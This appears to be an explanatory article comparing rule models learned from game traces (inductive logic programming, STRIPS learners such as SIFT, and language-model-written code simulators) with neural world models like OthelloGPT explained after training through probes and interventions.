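# Comparing learned symbolic rule models with post-hoc explanations of neural world models

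## What exactly is being compared?

A world model is whatever a system uses to predict which moves are possible in an environment and what those moves lead to. A program can learn one from records of play in two main ways. It can search for explicit rules, in logic or program code, that a person can read and that the program uses directly to make predictions. Or engineers can train a neural network to predict what happens next, and researchers then try to work out what the network has learned. Researchers usually compare the two approaches on games, because the rules of a game are known before any learning begins, so every prediction has a right answer.

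### A game with a key and a door

A small game can help define the terms. A player stands in a room with a key and a locked door, and has three moves: *wait*, *take* and *open*. Waiting is legal until the game ends. Taking the key is legal once. Opening the door is legal only if the player has taken the key, and it ends the game.

A trace is a record of one play-through: the sequence of moves, sometimes with the states or screens between them. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, work with a bare kind, a list of actions with no information about the states in between. Suppose a learner receives only lists of moves from the key-and-door game, and every list begins with *wait, take* and continues with waiting or opening:

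- wait, take, open
- wait, take, wait, open
- wait, take, wait, wait, open
- wait, take, wait, wait (the record stops with the door still shut)

The rules don't require that beginning. A player may take the key on the first move, or wait five times before taking it, but the training traces contain no such game. A rule can therefore match the true rules on every trace by accident and fail elsewhere. Such a rule is called a shortcut.

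An environment specification states the game's true rules exactly, in a form a machine can check. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) write it as a function W that maps the moves so far to the set of legal next moves. For the key-and-door game, W returns {wait, take} until the player takes the key, {wait, open} from then until the door opens, and the empty set afterwards.

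Bigger games need a formal language, such as the game description language, a form of logic with reserved words for legal moves, the next state, the end of the game and each player's reward. *Inductive general game playing* (Cropper, Evans and Law, 2019) collects 50 games specified in this language. Tic-tac-toe takes 32 rules and checkers takes 52.

Given a specification, "correct" can be defined precisely. Balogh and Jelasity call a model sound if the move it produces is legal after every legal sequence of moves that leaves the game unfinished. A counterexample is a legal sequence after which the model and the specification disagree, and a single illegal move disproves soundness. This is a modest requirement, since a model that always outputs *wait* in the key-and-door game is sound even though it contains nothing about keys or doors. Balogh and Jelasity settle for soundness for two reasons.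 A 1967 result rules out learning a model identical to the true one from sample sequences alone, even for quite simple formal languages, and a sound model is possible in theory under reasonable assumptions.

### The game, the model and the explanation

A rule model is a world model written as explicit rules, logic or program code. In the rock, paper, scissors game that Cropper and colleagues use, one rule adds one to a player's score if the player wins the round, and another defines winning as making a throw that beats the other player's. A computer predicts the next score by applying these rules to the current score and the two throws, so a person who reads the rules is reading the model that makes the prediction.

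A neural world model is a network that has learned from traces to predict the next move, state or screen, and it stores what it has learned in numerical weights. The standard example is OthelloGPT, a network of about 25 million weights for the board game Othello. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes its training data as 20 million games of random legal play, recorded only as moves. The network was given neither the board nor the rules, yet it picks legal moves more than 99% of the time. Other networks predict images. The one built in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) takes the last three screens and actions of a video game and predicts the colour of each of the 4,096 cells in the next screen.

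In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use "world model" more strictly, to mean a representation inside a network from which some simple function can recover the state of the world. Accurate prediction is not enough under this definition. A lookup table could predict every board in tic-tac-toe, but they think it unhelpful to say that the table has a model of the game. Their objection is fair if the question is how a network works, but the wider sense, in which any predictor counts, lets us compare rules and networks on the same terms.

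Nobody can read a network's weights as rules, so the second way needs a further step, a post-hoc explanation. This is an account of how the network works, made after training and separate from the network. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this work as taking the network apart, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing them. Researchers often use two tools, probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier researchers train to read a fact, such as the contents of a board square, from the network's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output). An intervention is a change researchers make inside the network to test whether the changed part affects the output.

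A rule model can be wrong only about the game. A reader may misunderstand a long rule set, but the rules are themselves the model. A neural network can also be wrong about the game, and a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the network, so both need checking. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, was writing about courts and hospitals, but the complaint also applies to games: with a flawed network and an incomplete explanation of it, "we must troubleshoot two models rather than one".

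Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, gives the measures that keep these gaps apart. Let h(x) be the right answer for a test case x, N(x) the network's output, and R(x) the output of rules that someone has extracted from the network. Then

- accuracy of the rules = 1 − P(R(x) ≠ h(x))
- fidelity of the rules = 1 − P(R(x) ≠ N(x))

where P is the proportion of test cases. Accuracy compares the rules with the truth, and fidelity compares them with the network. Wherever the network makes a mistake, the two conflict. Rules that copy the mistake gain fidelity and lose accuracy, while rules that give the right answer do the opposite. For someone trying to find out what is wrong with a network, an explanation that quietly corrects its errors is a bad one.

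The gaps can also add up. Whenever an explanation is wrong about the game, either it does not match the network or the network is wrong about the game. So if a network errs on 1% of test cases and its explanation mismatches it on 10%, someone who treats the explanation as a description of the game may be misled on up to 11% of cases.

Matching outputs is only part of fidelity, because an explanation can match a model's outputs closely and still misdescribe how the model produces them. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) separates external fidelity, which is agreement between predictions, from internal fidelity, which one can assess by checking whether the explanation and the model give weight to the same features. Rudin discusses a well-known case in which the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, a proprietary score that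 US courts use to predict reoffending. The simple model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use age and criminal history, which correlate with race, but not race itself.

### Four things that pass for learned rules

Much confusion arises because quite different objects look alike when written down. All are rules or something like rules, and all have some connection to learning.

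In the simplest case, a program induces rules from traces without a neural network. The learners that Cropper and colleagues tested receive facts about a state and the players' moves, along with positive examples (such as facts that hold in the next state) and negative examples (such as facts that do not). The learner looks for a logic program that implies every positive example and no negative one. Accuracy is the right measure here because there is no network for the rules to be faithful to.

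Núñez-Molina and colleagues learn rules indirectly, through a neural network. They train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict whether each action in a trace is possible at that point. Then, after each step of the training traces, they query the trained network about every basic fact of the state, such as whether a given block is clear. They assemble the answers into full states and derive rules from them. A fact becomes a precondition of an action if it held in at least 95% of the cases where the action occurred. A standard planning program then uses the resulting rules without the network.

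Zhou calls this rule extraction *using* neural networks, and contrasts it with rule extraction *for* neural networks, where the network stays in use and the rules are meant to explain it. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, extends the distinction to systems that act in an environment and sees no coherent middle ground between the two aims. Results from Núñez-Molina and colleagues show why the distinction matters. On a block-stacking task, two ordinary transformers misjudged most test traces longer than those in training, but the rules extracted from them using the short traces solved every planning problem. The rules were excellent replacements for the networks but would have been misleading explanations of them, because they don't reveal the failure on long traces.

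Rule-like text can also describe parts of a network without being able to stand in for the whole. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted small decision trees to the network's neurons, its individual computing units, and turned the trees into statements about when a neuron is active. For example, a neuron might be active when one named square is empty, the next holds an opponent's disc and the one beyond it holds the player's own. In one layer, the trees described 913 of 2,048 neurons well, leaving more than half without a good description of this kind. The statements closely resemble rules of Othello, but they predict a neuron's activity rather than a move's legality, so they should be tested for fidelity to the network.

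A code world model is a program, written by a language model, that simulates a game. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) give a language model the rules of a game in English and a few recorded games, and ask it to write the simulator in Python. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, lists what the program must supply: the starting state, the legal actions in any state, the state that follows an action, a test for the end of the game, and the final scores. Before using the program, researchers run an acceptance test to check that it reproduces a set of sampled traces. They return any errors to the language model for repair.

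The code counts as a rule model because it makes the predictions, even though a large neural network wrote it. Lehrach and colleagues describe it as a "formal specification" of the game's rules, but add that its value depends on the program being correct. Because the code is a learner's attempt at the rules and may contain mistakes, it should be kept separate from the environment specification, which can be used to find those mistakes.

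### What a fair comparison holds equal

These learners do not start from the same materials.

| Learner | What the traces contain | What the learner has besides the traces |
|---|---|---|
| Logic learners tested by Cropper and colleagues | States and moves, as logical facts, with positive and negative examples | The game's basic vocabulary, the types of its terms, and background facts such as which throw beats which |
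| Transformers of Núñez-Molina and colleagues | Actions, with labels for possible and impossible ones | Extra actions that reveal the initial state and facts about the final one |
| OthelloGPT, as Cao and colleagues describe it | Moves only | A list of move names |
| Code world models of Lehrach and colleagues | States, observations, legal actions and rewards | The rules in English, a fixed program interface, and all that the language model learned in its own training |
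| Screen predictor of Onoda and colleagues | Screens and actions | Earlier training on recordings of other games |

A fair comparison gives the symbolic rule learner and the neural world model the same traces, with the same information in them. A learner given board states has an advantage over one given only moves, which must infer that a board exists. Labels on impossible actions are also a large advantage, because ordinary records of play show only the actions players took, not which ones were impossible.

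A comparison should also account for the vocabulary each system is given in advance. A logic learner that starts with the word "cell" already has a concept that a network trained on move names must learn. The rules text matters even more for language models. When Aguilar Martín left one rule out of the text, the language models translated the rules they were given but did not infer the missing one from example traces, whatever form the examples took. Such a system may therefore score well while learning little from the traces. A language model's training data may also have included the rules of familiar games, so Lehrach and colleagues invented four new ones.

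Both sides also need the same scoring and the same held-out tests, meaning test cases that neither has seen. The choice of score can outweigh every other factor. In the video games that Onoda and colleagues study, copying the last screen gets 98.8% of the next screen's cells right, because most cells do not change. They therefore score each prediction on the cells that a rule of the game alters. The choice of test situations matters too. Bewley points out that a simplified copy's fidelity to its network can differ between the situations the network reaches and those the copy reaches.

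The last condition, an equal computing budget, is the hardest to apply. Aguilar Martín spent about two dollars on language-model calls for a set of experiments, but that excludes the far larger cost of training the language models. The total for the neural network should include the computation used to explain it. Núñez-Molina and colleagues describe their method of querying the trained transformer as computationally intensive.

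Onoda and colleagues come close to meeting all of this. Every model in their experiment sees the same events in the same order, with the same screens, actions and scoring, and every model that learns by adjusting its weights during the test gets the same number of updates. But they compare networks only with one another and with a simple lookup method, not with programs that write rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026) compares neural and rule-based world models on a set of crafting tasks. In its low-data condition, however, the network trained on only 100 examples while the rule learner kept the same data as in the full experiment, so we can't tell from those scores which kind of model needs less data. Few comparisons use identical traces. Most of the evidence comes from comparing a rule learner in one experiment with a network in another, where a gap between their scores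 may come from the materials as easily as from the method.

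## How does a program learn a game's rules from traces?

Three families of program learn explicit rules from traces. Inductive logic programming searches for rules in formal logic, planning-style learners work out what each action requires and what it changes, and language models write world models as code. Each needs different information before learning starts.

### Searching for logical rules

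In inductive logic programming (ILP), the learner receives positive examples E⁺, negative examples E⁻ and background knowledge B, a list of facts it can take as true. It has to find a hypothesis H, meaning a set of rules, such that

- B ∪ H ⊨ e for every example e in E⁺
- B ∪ H ⊭ e for every example e in E⁻

where ⊨ means "logically implies".

Cropper and colleagues illustrate the task with rock, paper, scissors. The game keeps a count of rounds, and the learner must discover how the count changes. In one example the count stands at 0. The background contains `true_step(0)`, meaning that the count is now 0, and the order of the numbers: `succ(0,1)`, `succ(1,2)` and `succ(2,3)`. The positive example is `next_step(1)`. The negative examples are `next_step(0)`, `next_step(2)` and `next_step(3)`. A learner could try three rules in turn (the arrow means "if", and capital letters stand for any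 value):

- `next_step(N) ← true_step(N)`. The count stays the same. This implies a negative example, `next_step(0)`, and misses the positive one.
- `next_step(N) ← succ(M,N)`. The next count is any number that follows another. This implies the positive example, but also two negative ones.
- `next_step(N) ← true_step(M), succ(M,N)`. The next count is the number after the current one. This implies `next_step(1)` and nothing else.

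The third rule is correct, but one example is not enough to show that. The fact `next_step(1)`, which makes the next count 1 whatever the current count is, fits equally well. A second example, in which the count goes from 1 to 2, eliminates it. A hypothesis must therefore fit all the training examples.

Real games allow far too many candidate rules to test them all. *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) describes how Popper, an ILP system, narrows the search by learning from failed candidates. If a candidate implies a negative example, every more general candidate does too, so Popper discards them all. If a candidate misses a positive example, Popper discards every more specific one. It then generates another candidate from those that remain, and repeats until one fits or none are left.

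ILP systems need a vocabulary in advance. Without `succ`, the learner in the example could not express "the next number" unless it built that idea from something else. Many systems also need limits on the form of the rules. Popper's user can cap the number of variables, conditions and clauses (single rules). Another system, Metagol, needs rule templates called metarules. *Logical reduction of metarules* (Cropper and Tourret, 2019) gives the example P(A,B) ← Q(A,C), R(C,B). If the learner replaces P with "grandparent" and both Q and R with "parent", it gets the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. With templates for one-place relations only, it could never learn that rule. But extra templates make the search larger, and Cropper and Tourret call the choice of templates a major open problem.

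Traces record only what happened, so Cropper and colleagues get negative examples by using the closed-world assumption, which treats any possible fact missing from a recorded state as false. This is safe for their games because the traces record complete states and a separate file lists the types of every term. If a trace left out part of the board, the assumption would turn true facts into negative examples.

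### The 50-game benchmark

Cropper and colleagues took their games from a competition in which programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game and must play it. They reversed the problem. Their software reads a game's true rules, lets every player choose at random among the legal moves, and records the states. It plays each game 1,000 times, for up to 100 steps, then turns the records into examples of four targets:

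- *legal*: which moves each player may make
- *next*: which facts will hold in the next state
- *goal*: what reward each player has
- *terminal*: whether the game is over

A single state is enough for an example of *legal*, *goal* or *terminal*. An example of *next* needs two consecutive states, with the earlier one as background and the later one as the facts to predict.

Nobody designed these games to be easy to learn, and the background knowledge includes only basic concepts. For Connect Four, for instance, it doesn't include the concept of a line of discs. The competition's rules for scoring that game take 14 clauses containing 72 literals (a literal is one elementary statement, such as the contents of a cell). They are that short only because they first define rows, columns, diagonals and lines. Without those intermediate concepts, the same rules need more than 400 literals. A learner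 must either invent the concepts or find the much longer set of rules.

The researchers gave four ILP systems 30 minutes for each target. They also tested a simple method that predicts by a vote among the five most similar training states. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each method solved with no errors on the test data.

| Method | *goal* | *legal* | *next* | *terminal* | All tasks |
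|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILASP (adapted version) | 46 | 44 | 18 | 52 | 40 |
| Metagol | 48 | 28 | 6 | 52 | 34 |
| Aleph | 32 | 18 | 4 | 16 | 18 |
| ASPAL | 4 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 10 |
| Five most similar states | 34 | 22 | 0 | 18 | 19 |

ILASP scores 86% on balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on positive and negative examples. The stricter measure, on which it scores 40%, is more useful for planning because a simulator feeds each predicted state into the next prediction, so small errors accumulate. Even 40% overstates what ILASP learned, since about 4% of the tasks contain no positive examples and an empty set of rules solves them. A working simulator also needs correct *next* rules, which ILASP found for 18% of the games, so it learned at most nine of the 50 games completely.

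The systems usually failed by running out of time rather than by learning wrong rules. When ILASP finished, its answer was nearly always perfect. One exception was the game Untwisty Corridor, where the training data for *terminal* contained no finished game. ILASP returned an empty set of rules, under which the game never ends, so it missed the ending in the test data.

Random play may partly cause such gaps, because it can leave some rules unused. In *Inducing game rules from varying quality game play*, Flynn (2020) replaced the random players with Sancho, which won the 2014 competition. Some games became easier to learn and others harder, with no statistically significant trend overall.

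No later result clearly replaces the 40% figure, because researchers have since mostly tested on small selections from the benchmark. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) uses two of its games, and *Learning programs with magic values* (2022) uses four. In the best recent result, Benterki and colleagues report that Popper solved all 30 tasks in a mixed collection, in an average of 82 seconds. Their own system, in which a language model proposes rules and a logic engine checks them, also solved all 30, even when they replaced every meaningful name with a code. But only nine of those tasks came from the 50-game benchmark, which has four targets for each game.

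Some tasks are still slow to learn. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) reports learning times with and without a step that removes candidate rules in advance. The step cut the time for one *next* task in a game of buttons and lights from 3,600 seconds to 236. The time for a task in another game, Lightboard, stayed at 3,600 seconds, which appears to be the time limit. ILP has clearly improved since 2019, but these results don't show how much of the benchmark it would now solve.

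### Actions as preconditions and effects

Planning researchers usually describe an environment one action at a time, in a notation called STRIPS. A state is a set of true facts, and each action a has three lists. Its preconditions, pre(a), must all be true before the action can happen. Its add effects, add(a), become true afterwards, and its delete effects, del(a), become false. If the preconditions hold in state s, the next state is

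s′ = (s ∪ add(a)) \ del(a)

where the backslash means "without". Any fact on neither the add list nor the delete list keeps its value, so no rule has to state what stays the same.

Blocksworld, a standard test problem, has a robot hand that piles up blocks. To stack block x on block y, the hand must be holding x and nothing may be on top of y:

| Part of *stack(x, y)* | Facts |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | the hand holds x; y is clear |
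| Add effects | x is on y; x is clear; the hand is empty |
| Delete effects | the hand holds x; y is clear |

Núñez-Molina and colleagues recovered this action from a trained transformer, but algorithms without neural networks can also learn such rules. The task is fairly easy if the traces show every state. A learner can find an action's effects by comparing the states before and after it, and its preconditions by checking what was true each time it occurred. The task is much harder if the traces contain only actions, because the learner also has to work out which facts exist.

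LOCM, an earlier system by Cresswell and colleagues, learns a game's rules by following individual objects. For example, a trace might mention a ball in a *pick*, then a *drop*, then another *pick*, with no other action involving that ball in between. LOCM uses such sequences to build a small diagram of the conditions an object can be in and the actions that move it between them. It is fast, but it relies on rules of thumb and can miss hidden facts.

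*Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2024) gives a simple case where LOCM fails. An action requires two conditions and makes both false, and other actions restore them one at a time. One hidden condition is enough to explain why the action never occurs twice in a row, so LOCM finds only one of the two. The resulting model would allow the action when only that condition holds.

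Their own algorithm, SIFT, tests guesses about hidden facts. Consider a delivery robot that picks up object o in cell c, moves to cell d, drops the object and picks it up again:

*pick(o, c), move(c, d), drop(o, d), pick(o, d)*

One guess is that each object has a hidden property that *pick* and *drop* change but *move* does not. SIFT assumes that every effect changes whether a fact is true, so two successive changes to the same property must go in opposite directions. For object o, the sequence is *pick, drop, pick*. This fits if *pick* switches the property on and *drop* switches it off, so SIFT keeps the guess. A person would call the property "being carried", but SIFT doesn't name it, and the opposite property would work equally well.

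Another guess is that only *pick* changes the property. The trace would then contain two changes in a row by *pick*, which would have to switch the property both on and off, so SIFT rejects that guess. A third guess, that only *drop* changes the property, fits this short trace because *drop* occurs just once. A longer trace with two drops would eliminate it.

SIFT builds its model from the surviving guesses, which directly determine the actions' effects. A fact becomes a precondition of an action if it had the same value before every recorded use of that action. Gösgens and colleagues prove that, for any set of rules meeting their assumption, some finite collection of traces leads SIFT to an equivalent model. The proof requires traces that also reveal when two traces pass through the same state. It doesn't show how to tell whether a collection is sufficient, which may be impossible in general,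 so the researchers check the learned rules by experiment.

SIFT's running time depends mainly on the number of guesses it tests. Each test is quick, taking time proportional to the length of the traces. But a guess is a set of ways in which actions might affect a fact, so k ways give 2ᵏ − 1 possible guesses. In Gripper, a small problem about a robot carrying balls between rooms, there are 14 ways to affect a fact about two objects, which gives 16,383 guesses. SIFT reduces this number by inferring object types from the traces. If no object ever appears both where a ball belongs and where a room belongs, SIFT treats balls and rooms as different types and discards guesses that mix them up. This leaves 21 guesses, and removing mirror images leaves 12. Without these reductions, a game whose actions involve many objects would quickly have too many guesses to test.

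The researchers gave SIFT five random traces from each of 14 problems and tested the learned rules on larger versions, such as a sliding puzzle with 15 tiles after training on one with eight. In 12 problems, the rules passed every test in all 25 runs, after traces of between 25 and 800 actions. The other two were Grid, where a robot opens locked cells with keys, and Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes around a warehouse. Even with traces of 10,000 actions, the rules passed 0% of the tests for Grid and 4% for Sokoban. Random play in Sokoban soon leaves the boxes stuck, and the rest of the trace is uninformative. When the researchers added an action for pulling boxes, SIFT learned the game from traces of 300 actions.

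These results depend on detailed traces. The traces given to SIFT contain no states, but they name every object that an action involves. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026) acknowledge in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* that such traces often presume knowledge of the rules the learner is supposed to find. In a sliding puzzle, a player moves a tile left. The trace SIFT needs also names the tile, the position it leaves and the position it reaches, so whoever prepared the trace already knew that those three things matter.

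Two newer algorithms, SIFT+ and SYNTH+, can learn from traces that contain less information. SIFT+ uses only actions, but it can fill in some of the missing objects. If a Blocksworld trace contains *drop* without naming a block, SIFT+ can infer from the other actions that the hand holds at most one block at a time, so *drop* must refer to the block being held. SYNTH+ also uses partial views of the state. This lets it learn the sliding puzzle from moves that name no objects, provided the traces always show where the gap is and which tiles are around it. SYNTH+ builds on SYNTH, the algorithm in *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025), which also accepts actions with missing objects but requires complete states.

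SIFT and its successors assume that the traces contain no errors. A single false entry could make SIFT permanently reject a correct guess, although the SIFT paper suggests waiting for several contradictions before rejecting one. These methods also learn only which actions are possible and what those actions change, not how the game is scored.

### Programs written by language models

Lehrach and colleagues start with much more information. They give their language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the game's rules in English as well as five traces of random play, so the traces serve mainly to catch mistakes.

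The program must follow the format of OpenSpiel, a software library for games, so that standard planning software can use it. Besides the usual functions for legal moves, next states, endings and scores, the program needs a function that returns what each player can observe and another that returns the probabilities of chance events, such as dice rolls.

The first version often contains errors. To find them, the researchers' software turns every step of the traces into unit tests, which are small pass-or-fail checks. Each test runs the new code on a recorded situation and compares the result with the record. The tests cover the next state, the observations, the rewards and the legality of moves, and the code must also run without crashing. The program's transition accuracy is the share of tests it passes.

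The language model then repairs the program. In the simpler method, the software adds each failure to one long conversation and requests a corrected version. The other method keeps several versions in a tree and chooses which to repair next, favouring those that pass many tests or have had few repairs. Each request contains the chosen code and the error report from a failed test. If a repair makes the program worse, the search can return to an earlier version in the tree. The process stops when every test passes or after 500 attempts.

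Lehrach and colleagues tested ten games. The table shows the average number of language model calls with the tree method, and the accuracy of the finished programs on moves from games outside the training traces. The last five games have hidden information, which the training traces revealed.

| Game | Calls | Accuracy on new moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 2.0 | 100% |
| Connect Four | 2.0 | 100% |
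| Generalised tic-tac-toe (invented) | 2.4 | 100% |
| Generalised chess (invented) | 5.2 | 100% |
| Backgammon | 16.8 | 99.9% |
| Leduc poker | 4.4 | 99.8% |
| Quadranto (invented) | 6.0 | 100% |
| Bargaining | 23.0 | 98.3% |
| Hand of War (invented) | 144.0 | 98.1% |
| Gin rummy | 500.0 | 75% |

Gin rummy was the only game whose programs never passed all the training tests, and the paper reports that they were 79% accurate on new moves. Lehrach and colleagues blame the game's scoring, which has several interdependent stages. Hand of War is more worrying in one respect, because its programs passed every training test and still got about one new move in fifty wrong.

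A correct simulator does not choose good moves by itself, so the researchers combine it with Monte Carlo tree search. From the current position, the search uses the code to play out many continuations, records how well each move turns out, and spends more time on the promising moves. It runs 1,000 simulations before every move. In some games the language model also writes a function that estimates how good a position is, so the search does not have to play every continuation to the end. This helped in only two of the ten games.

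The resulting player matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of the ten games. However, many of its wins were forfeits, which occur when a player attempts an illegal move. Gemini forfeited all 200 games of backgammon, 189 of 200 games of generalised chess and nearly all its games of gin rummy. These results show that the code kept track of legal moves better than Gemini did, but they are weak evidence about strategy. Connect Four is better evidence, because the code-based player won all 200 games, only three of them by forfeit.

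A harder opponent used the same search with the game's true rules. Lehrach and colleagues describe the two players as similarly good in all five games without hidden information. The scores support this in Connect Four but not in backgammon, where the player with the learned rules won only 8 of 100 games when it went first and 7 when it went second, despite a transition accuracy of 99.9%. The paper does not explain the backgammon result. In gin rummy, a poor simulator led the learned program to forfeit 94% of its games against the player with the true rules.

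### Games with hidden information

Card games add another problem because a player must plan without knowing the full state. Lehrach and colleagues therefore ask the language model for an additional program, called an inference function. It takes everything a player has seen and done and proposes a complete history that could have produced it, including the other players' cards. To test the function, the software runs the proposed history through the simulator and checks that the player would have seen the same things. A history that passes is possible according to the simulator, but it may not be likely.

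The search then works with many proposed histories. In a poker game with only a jack, a queen and a king, a player holding the king knows that the opponent has one of the other two. The search tries both possibilities and pools the results for all positions that look the same to the player. It must choose the same move against the jack and the queen, because the player cannot see which card the opponent holds.

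In the experiments so far, the training traces showed all the cards after the event, a condition the researchers call "open deck". This is realistic for a game's designer but not for someone who joins an unfamiliar game online. In the "closed deck" condition, the traces contain only one player's own observations and actions. Most tests of the simulator are then impossible because there are no recorded states to compare with. The remaining tests check whether the code can infer a possible history from the observations and reproduce those observations from it, and whether it runs without crashing in random play. A simulator and an inference function could pass because they are consistent with each other, even if both are wrong about the game. The English rules and the fixed program format make this less likely but do not rule it out.

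The results are weaker. In Bargaining, the programs passed every round-trip test on the training traces but only 67% on new games. On new games, they passed 97% in Leduc poker, 95% in Quadranto and 10% in gin rummy. The learned players were still competitive with Gemini in most games. In gin rummy, however, the program forfeited 97 of 100 games against an opponent that moved at random when the program went first, and 99 when it went second.

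## How is a neural network trained on traces and then explained?

The programs in the previous section produce rules that a person can read, but a neural network has to be explained in a separate step after training. OthelloGPT, described earlier, illustrates both training and explanation. Researchers have since used the same methods on networks for chess and other games.

Othello is a two-player game that starts with four discs in the centre of a 64-square board. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that a straight line of the opponent's discs, in any direction, lies between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The discs in between then flip to the player's colour. A player with no such move misses the turn. One move can change discs on the far side of the board, and a disc may change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show what the board looks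 like.

### Training on moves alone

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built OthelloGPT to test whether a network that only predicts the next item in a sequence learns more than a long list of correlations. They treated each game as a sentence and each move as a word. The vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square except the four in the centre, and nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4.

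Training repeats a short cycle:

1. The network receives the first moves of a recorded game and turns each one into a list of 512 numbers.
2. Eight layers update these numbers in turn. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier moves to later ones, and a block of neurons combines the information at each move.
3. The network gives each of the 60 squares a probability of being the next move.
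4. The training program computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the move that actually came next. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the penalty.

The network can learn which moves are legal from traces that contain only legal moves, because the players chose at random. If K moves are legal in a position, each comes next with probability 1/K. The average penalty is lowest when the network assigns probability 1/K to each legal move and zero to all others.

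After training, the move the network rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02%. A network that learned from about 112,000 championship games had an error rate of 5.17%. It had far less data, and expert players do not choose evenly among the legal moves.

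These error rates cover only the network's most likely move. Cao and colleagues added up the probability that OthelloGPT gives to all illegal moves, and found that it grows during the game and reaches 7.1% by move 58. Sampling moves from the network's predictions would therefore break the rules more often than always choosing the most likely move, especially near the end of the game.

### Reading the board with probes

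The network could have reached its low error rate by keeping track of the board or by relying on patterns in the move list. To find out which, Li and colleagues trained probes, which are classifiers that predict the contents of a square from the network's activations. They ran recorded games through the network, saved its activations after each layer, and used an ordinary program to work out the true contents of every square. They then trained a probe for each square and tested it on positions not used in training.

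The simplest kind is a linear probe. For each possible answer, it multiplies each of the 512 activations by a weight and adds up the results. It then chooses the answer with the highest total. Each set of 512 weights defines a direction in the space of activations, so a full set of probes, with three answers for each of 64 squares, has 192 directions. Researchers like linear probes because they can compute so little. A more powerful probe might work out the board from the moves by itself, in which case researchers would learn little about the network from its success.

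Li and colleagues used their probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27% error of similar probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer of computation, reduced the error to 1.7%. The researchers concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a linear form.

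*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the labels were the problem. Linear probes worked almost perfectly when the labels marked each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Labels | Kind of probe | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
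| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

The difference arises because a linear probe can't multiply two numbers in the activations together. Suppose the activations contain a number m for an occupied square, which is 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. A linear probe can only add m and t in some proportion, so it can't recover the colour, but a nonlinear probe can. About 53% of the squares in the test positions of Li and colleagues were empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc would score about 76%, close to what the linear probe achieved.

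Relative labels also suit the task, because the network predicts moves for both players and the rules are the same for each once the colours are swapped. Black and white seemed the obvious labels to the people studying the network. A probe can therefore fail because researchers chose the wrong labels, even when the network has the information they are looking for.

Successful probes can mislead too, because the moves themselves give away part of the answer. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much by training simple predictors on a record of who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, without ever flipping a disc. They got 80% of squares right for black, white and empty. Garg's linear probe for the same labels scored only 74%, so it gave no evidence that the network computes flips. For "mine", "yours" and "empty", the simple predictors reached 81% and the linear probe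 99%. Garg reports such results as a share of the possible improvement:

(probe accuracy − simple accuracy) / (1 − simple accuracy)

This share is 92% for the linear probe with relative labels but only 45% for a nonlinear probe with black and white labels, the kind that supplied the original evidence that the network represents the board internally. Both shares may be too low because Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than the earlier researchers did.

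Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the computation that produces the board. Attention heads in the first layer pass on which squares players have already used, and after that step a linear probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to the current player's past moves and others only to the opponent's. Linear probes can also detect which discs the latest move flipped. The network cannot replay the game one move at a time, because that would take about as many layers as there are moves, and it has only eight.

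Cao and colleagues trained linear probes to detect rule violations. The probes separated legal moves from illegal ones and distinguished three types of illegal move: those that land on an occupied square, those that capture nothing, and those that only the opponent could make. The researchers also tried a detector that needs no labelled examples and measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next. It scored a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, where chance is 50%, which is too weak to catch individual violations reliably. Cao and colleagues leave open whether the probe directions affect the network's choices.

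### Editing the board

A probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network might not use it. Interventions test whether it does.

Suppose A4 is empty, B4 holds an opponent's disc and C4 holds one of the player's own. A4 is then a legal move because it captures the disc on B4. If researchers edit the network's activations so that a probe classifies B4 as "mine", that capture is no longer possible on the internal board. A network that uses this board to predict moves should then stop predicting A4, unless A4 captures a disc in another direction, even though the list of moves it received has not changed.

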